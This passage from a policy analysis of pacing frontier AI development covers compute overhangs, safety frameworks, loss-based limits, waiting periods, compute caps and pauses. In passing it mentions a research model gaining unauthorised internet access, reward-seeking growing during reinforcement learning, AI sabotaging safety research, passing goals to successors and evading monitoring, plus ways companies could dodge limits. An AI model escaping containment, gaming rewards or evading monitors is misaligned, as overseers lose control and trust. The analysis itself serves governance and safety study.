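| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year. Epoch AI also expects investors to split very large expansions into smaller steps voluntarily. An investor unsure of the return would rather pay for a tenfold increase, and wait for the resulting product to earn money before deciding on the next one, than pay for a thousandfold increase immediately.

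So money and construction do force companies to scale in steps, to some extent. But a tenfold step is large by the standards of people who worry about safety, and investors check whether a model is profitable rather than safe. These limits can also weaken. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a year or two was typical. Spending had not slowed by late 2026, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put annual growth in compute spending at about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

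### What a company could do with the chips it has

Construction times limit how fast a company's total computing power can grow. A single training run can grow much faster, because the company can take chips from its other work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 30 percent of that. If OpenAI had put every chip into one run for three months, then

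training compute ≈ 1.7 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ operations

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by common estimates, so the new model would have had about 200 times its training compute. A longer run would add more compute, though Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of money.

Nobody expected OpenAI to do this. The company would have had to cut off about a billion users and stop its experiments. Its chips were of several designs and spread over many sites, and it might not have had enough good text to train a model that large. The calculation still shows that a leap is possible when computing power is scarce, though it would require large sacrifices. A company might accept them if it thought a rival was about to overtake it, or if it expected the new model to do most of its research.

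So far, developers have kept steps in training compute fairly small because they had better uses for their chips. Even the backlog that gw thinks OpenAI used up in 2026 went into several models, so it would be a modest overhang that OpenAI released in steps of its own choosing.

The second claim is therefore mostly right. Shortages and construction times limit how far a developer can scale, but that limit does not depend on which model was the last one anyone understood. Within the limit, a developer takes small steps only if it chooses to or someone requires it to.

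### Leaps from better methods

A developer can also take a large step without using more compute. Second Thoughts reports that American developers have been cutting the cost of a given level of capability tenfold each year. At that rate, today's best model would become 1,000 times cheaper over a three-year freeze, which seems to far exceed the 16-fold increase from hardware.

However, the two figures measure different things. Making an existing ability cheaper is easier than producing a new one, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A thousandfold drop in the cost of matching an old model doesn't mean that today's budget would buy a model as good as one trained with 1,000 times the compute.

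Hans Gundlach and colleagues give another reason for doubt in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate was that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important improvements one at a time from small models and found that those improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements they found in published research added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute.

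Suppose a new design needs half as much compute as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. After five such increases, it needs only one sixty-fourth as much. Researchers limited by a freeze to the small experiment would see only the twofold improvement. A freeze should therefore slow progress in methods, because some of the best ones show their full benefit only at a larger scale.

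The same fact makes the end of a freeze more dangerous. A 16-fold increase in scale would raise the new design's advantage by a further factor of 2.3, so the old design would need about a 37-fold increase to make the same gain. Researchers would get little warning of this difference from small experiments unless they ran them at several sizes and looked for a trend.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes expects a much larger leap. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain, rather than from language models. He thinks it will need very little computing power by current standards, and has suggested that one gaming graphics card might be enough to run a human-level system. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 further person-years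 of research, which a large company could in theory supply in weeks.

The brain is the best evidence that such efficiency is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly compare a data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a human being, who uses about 100 watts. Colossus requires roughly 300 megawatts, as much power as three million human bodies use. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, and the comparison is little help in predicting how soon anyone will find an equally efficient algorithm.

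Gundlach and colleagues' results count somewhat against Byrnes. The most important design change in the period they studied produced a system that kept improving as developers added compute over several years, not one that was powerful on a small budget. This gave people many intermediate models to examine. Reasoning models are a more recent example. The step from GPT-4o to o3 owed much to a new training method, but OpenAI released o1 in between.

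Past methods don't rule out a future one of a different kind, though, and AI systems now help search for it. If Byrnes is right, how many chips exist matters far more than how quickly developers have used them. The chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and a method that needed so little computing power would suddenly turn all of them into an overhang.

### When scaling steps matter

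The size of a scaling step matters most while developers keep their methods roughly the same, because new ability then comes mainly from more compute. Under those conditions, researchers can learn about a run at 16 times the scale by studying a model trained at four times the scale.

Scale is a poorer guide to a system's abilities when new ones come from post-training. It would be almost no guide to the kind of system Byrnes expects, whose training run might be too small for anyone to notice.

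The case against holding back is weaker in 2026 than in 2023. Few chips are idle, and much of the future growth in the number of chips depends on money investors could withhold. A temporary limit would still be risky if it let chips pile up and then ended all at once. Without any limit, the most likely route to a leap in scale is a company moving its existing chips into one training run. It could do that within months, and its customers might notice only slower service.

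## Rules that limit the size or the speed of steps

Written rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would once have applied to such a run. In 2023 and 2024, each company said it would test a model again whenever the model's effective compute had grown by a set multiple. The rules required the developer to examine the model during a large increase in scale, but did not forbid the increase. Several proposals from late 2026 are stricter and would require a developer that reached the limit to stop or wait.

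### Tests at fixed increases in compute

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024. If k is the multiple, then

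tests in a tenfold increase = ln 10 / ln k

| Developer | Multiple | Tests in a tenfold increase | Fall in avoidable loss between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 3.3 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 4 | 1.7 | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 1.3 | 24% |

The last column applies the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues to a model like Chinchilla. During a 100-fold increase, OpenAI would have tested six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. A developer that tests less often needs a wider safety margin. If it tests after every sixfold increase, the tests have to give warning at least a sixfold increase before a model becomes dangerous. Otherwise, the model could become dangerous between two tests.

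Outsiders could hardly have checked compliance, because each company made its own estimates of effective compute. The rules could also miss gains that need little training compute, such as those from letting a model work longer or giving it better tools. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly covered these gains by also testing every three months.

Absolute limits on compute may also miss some of the most capable models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, these included models that advanced the frontier. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The law also counts later fine-tuning, so its totals may not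 match McCandlish's exactly, but a company could apparently come close to leading the field with models below the threshold.

The companies have since moved from intervals to capability thresholds. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and it then needs safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and it then needs safeguards during development too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI added a review before staff can use a research model and another before release. Google DeepMind's 2025 version requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, once a model reaches a critical level of ability. For models that are good at AI research, the requirement also covers large-scale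 internal use.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, relies on published risk reports, a safety roadmap and some outside review. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's defence of the change, argues that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

Thresholds track danger better than multiples of compute do, but they don't limit the size of a step. A company may make a leap of any size as long as its safeguards are good enough for the resulting model. It can also loosen its own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The least careful developer could therefore lead others to weaken their rules.

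### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's proposals of November 2026 would apply to every leading developer. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed "common limits", which developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misconduct. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve. A series of such limits, set close together, would divide progress into steps and attach a condition to each.

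Altman and Brockman made the idea company policy on 30 November. Their reason, given in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is that AI should increase people's power over their own lives. Constantin (2026) summarises the two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people may loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

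Neither proposal includes a number for the first limit. Pachocki names a range of loss in which he expects further transformative abilities, but does not make it the limit. Constantin adds that the 30 November post leaves out who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary on the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is fair to the post as written, since no developer could yet breach it. But a number would be easy to add, and a developer could forecast whether its next model would cross it.

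Loss also reflects progress that compute does not. Tenobrus, a commentator from METR whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

Companies would first have to agree on how to calculate loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 800 for each. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.80, while one that divides it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.64. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model but not the first. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens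 would solve this, as long as both companies used the same text.

Kaplan's objections, published on 4 December, are harder to fix. He welcomes the proposal but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out with his figures. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss but a capability score of only 137, before the stronger o3. Another is that a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong.

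His third objection is that the limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three objections, because Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during this kind of training. A rule meant to keep steps small could move development into the stage where a dangerous habit may grow. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

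### Deciding when a developer may continue

A conditional limit also requires someone to judge whether the condition has been met. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". He also thinks such a rule may slow development too late, like a driver who brakes only near a cliff and finds that the brakes are weaker than he thought.

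Westover writes for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it. His colleagues are less negative. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) considers a ceiling on risk the ideal rule if independent assessors could apply it well. Its example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month. A company that stayed exactly at that limit would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²) and 45 percent over five years. A monthly ceiling therefore needs to fall over time or come with a limit on total risk.

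### Waiting periods

Amodei's plan for federal law would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks each time they start training it or using it internally, submit it to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block models that reached certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. The plan would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

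Amodei proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. He wants to prevent models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, but he doesn't want to ban all use of AI in AI research, because companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. The waiting period is meant to separate the two.

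Requiring companies to wait before using a new model for AI research limits the speed of the feedback loop and gives people time to study each model before it influences the next. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a longer wait, of perhaps nine months after a model's training ends. They point out that this also delays the moment when AI could sabotage safety research or pass its own goals on to the next model.

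The words "significantly greater" could create a loophole, since a company that improves its model by a few percent every few weeks might never have to wait. To close it, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that completed the waiting period.

To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would also need audited records of the company's computer use, even though the rule isn't about compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any limit of this kind by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors.

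### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, and the company describes it as an experiment. It has also let in embedded evaluators and delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and would postpone the run further if necessary. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

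Outsiders cannot tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Anthropic's loss record gives this some support, because it includes an unreleased model from November. 机器之心 says this model has a much lower loss than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, and is clearly more capable. The delay may still have been genuine, since Anthropic might otherwise have started the next run at once. Another reader argues that an employee would probably expose a false public statement of this kind.

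### Caps on computing power for research

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit an input, computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than a fixed share of it to improve capabilities, with 15 percent as their main example. Companies would move the rest to customers, safety research and protection against misuse. In an illustration with a slightly looser limit, the share for capabilities drops from 66 to 20 percent, and the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

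On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) explain how inspectors would check it:

1. The company records every job its chips perform, including who started it, how long it ran, and which model and data it used.
2. People and AI classifiers sort the jobs into work that could improve capabilities and work that could not, and estimate how many chips stood idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
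4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand determined cheating. A company might rent chips under another name or label capabilities research as something else. They think further measures could help auditors keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15 percent might really be using 21 percent.

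The effect of a limit on capabilities research depends on what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would deliberately define it too broadly, because they think wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than leaving a large gap. They reject the simplest definition, which would include everything an AI company does, because it would leave no exempt computing power for safety research.

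Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway feedback loop in AI research, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share of computing power from 66 to 15 percent is a 4.4-fold reduction, which a company would make up in 13 to 16 months if its total computing power grew three- to fourfold a year. The cap therefore delays progress only once, unless regulators keep lowering it. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

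In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) reaches a different view about where computing power for safety should come from. Gan models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If development at full speed has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the risk to 14 percent in Gan's main case. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point.

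Larsen and Dean's plan would do nearly the opposite and give customers much more. But Gan's model includes a deadline for every level of capability and a limit on how much service customers may lose. These assumptions rule out the slowdown of many years that the AI Futures Project ultimately wants. The result also depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

### Pauses

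OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the second pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin.

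According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause therefore led to lasting repairs. But OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when the repairs were good enough, and nothing prevented the next model from being a large step.

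A government could order a broader pause. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. This would be fairly simple to enforce because all training would be illegal. They see it as a stopgap until better rules are ready. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers a pause a blunder if development later resumes from a worse position, for example because chips have accumulated in the meantime. He prefers to adjust the speed of development to how well institutions are coping, but concedes that no one knows what this means in practice.

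Anthropic has proposed an international mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modeled on missile arms-control agreements. The company wrote, in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to agree. They would also need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic later delayed training, which is some evidence against this view, though it is unclear how much the company lost by it.

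### Estimates of the delay

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much each of Amodei's measures would delay the arrival of two kinds of AI. The first matches the best human researchers and can do all AI research. The second can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
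|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

For the six-week training delay, Lifland gives a single figure of only 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive, which he thinks is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians from wide ranges. For the longer waiting period, he also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. For the 14-day period, he assumes that Anthropic maintains it for as long as rapid progress lasts.

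The delays are much shorter than one might expect because research continues in the meantime. During a waiting period, the company still has its previous model. If the new model would make research m times as fast as the old one does, then a wait of W days costs

delay = W × (1 − 1/m)

Suppose each new model speeds up research by 25 percent, so that m is 1.25. A 14-day wait then sets research back 2.8 days per model, or about 17 days over six models, which is close to Lifland's figure for the first event. A 75-day wait sets it back 15 days per model and 90 days over six, provided each wait ends before the next model arrives. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows why the rule has little effect while AI helps only a little, and why the effect grows as AI takes over the research. The six-week training delay has an even smaller effect, probably because Anthropic's researchers could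 keep improving their methods during the delay and use them in the postponed run.

In a more generous estimate, Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. He still considers this almost worthless when Anthropic could instead stop trying to build such a system.

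These figures measure only delay. A waiting period could do more for safety than its length suggests if researchers found a serious fault in a model before that model began work on the next one. The faults in OpenAI's long-running model appeared soon after staff began to use it, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover the incident involving Opus 4.6.

### Whether to stop alone

Amodei rejects a general pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, since developers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He thinks the longer waiting period is a good first step but would extend it further.

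Häggström goes further and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with a rough calculation. If Anthropic believes AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well with Anthropic in the lead and 60 percent with a rival in the lead, stopping alone makes matters worse.

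This holds only if stopping would not change what the rivals do. Suppose Anthropic's withdrawal might cause a general slowdown, and that AI would turn out well 95 percent of the time if it did. With the other two figures unchanged, Anthropic should stop if the chance of a slowdown is above 57 percent (0.20/0.35). People who favour stopping unilaterally hope it would alarm governments and the public into acting. No leading company has tried it, so neither side has much evidence.

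### Competition with China

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The two-month delay that Lifland expects from the longer waiting period would fit within that lead. A one-year delay from a compute cap could use up all of it. The slowdown that Lifland wants would last many years, far longer than the lead, which is why he thinks China would have to agree to it.

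However, each month of slowdown in the United States would probably shrink its lead over China by less than a month. Lifland and colleagues expect China to slow too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, more computing power means more researchers as well as more experiments. The advantage could shrink if export controls on chips failed, and it would matter less if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls while it seeks a safety agreement with China.

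### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. Parts of the plan could have this effect, because risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's.

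The waiting period doesn't fit the charge well, because it would place the heaviest burden on the companies whose models advance the frontier, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An industry that wanted to write weak rules for itself would normally ask for limits on stricter state laws and for protection from lawsuits. Westover's worry about capture is more specific and harder to dismiss, because auditors who depend on companies for access and information could approve models they do not understand.

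### Bills in Congress

Three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress on 4 December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Limit on how fast capabilities grow |
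|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | No |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models do to third parties | Yes, if the government requires one |

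Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not by itself limit the steps a company takes internally. The SAFE AI Act could limit them, but it has made the least legislative progress of the three, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, when the longer waiting period begins in Lifland's model, most of it would not apply until the middle of 2028.
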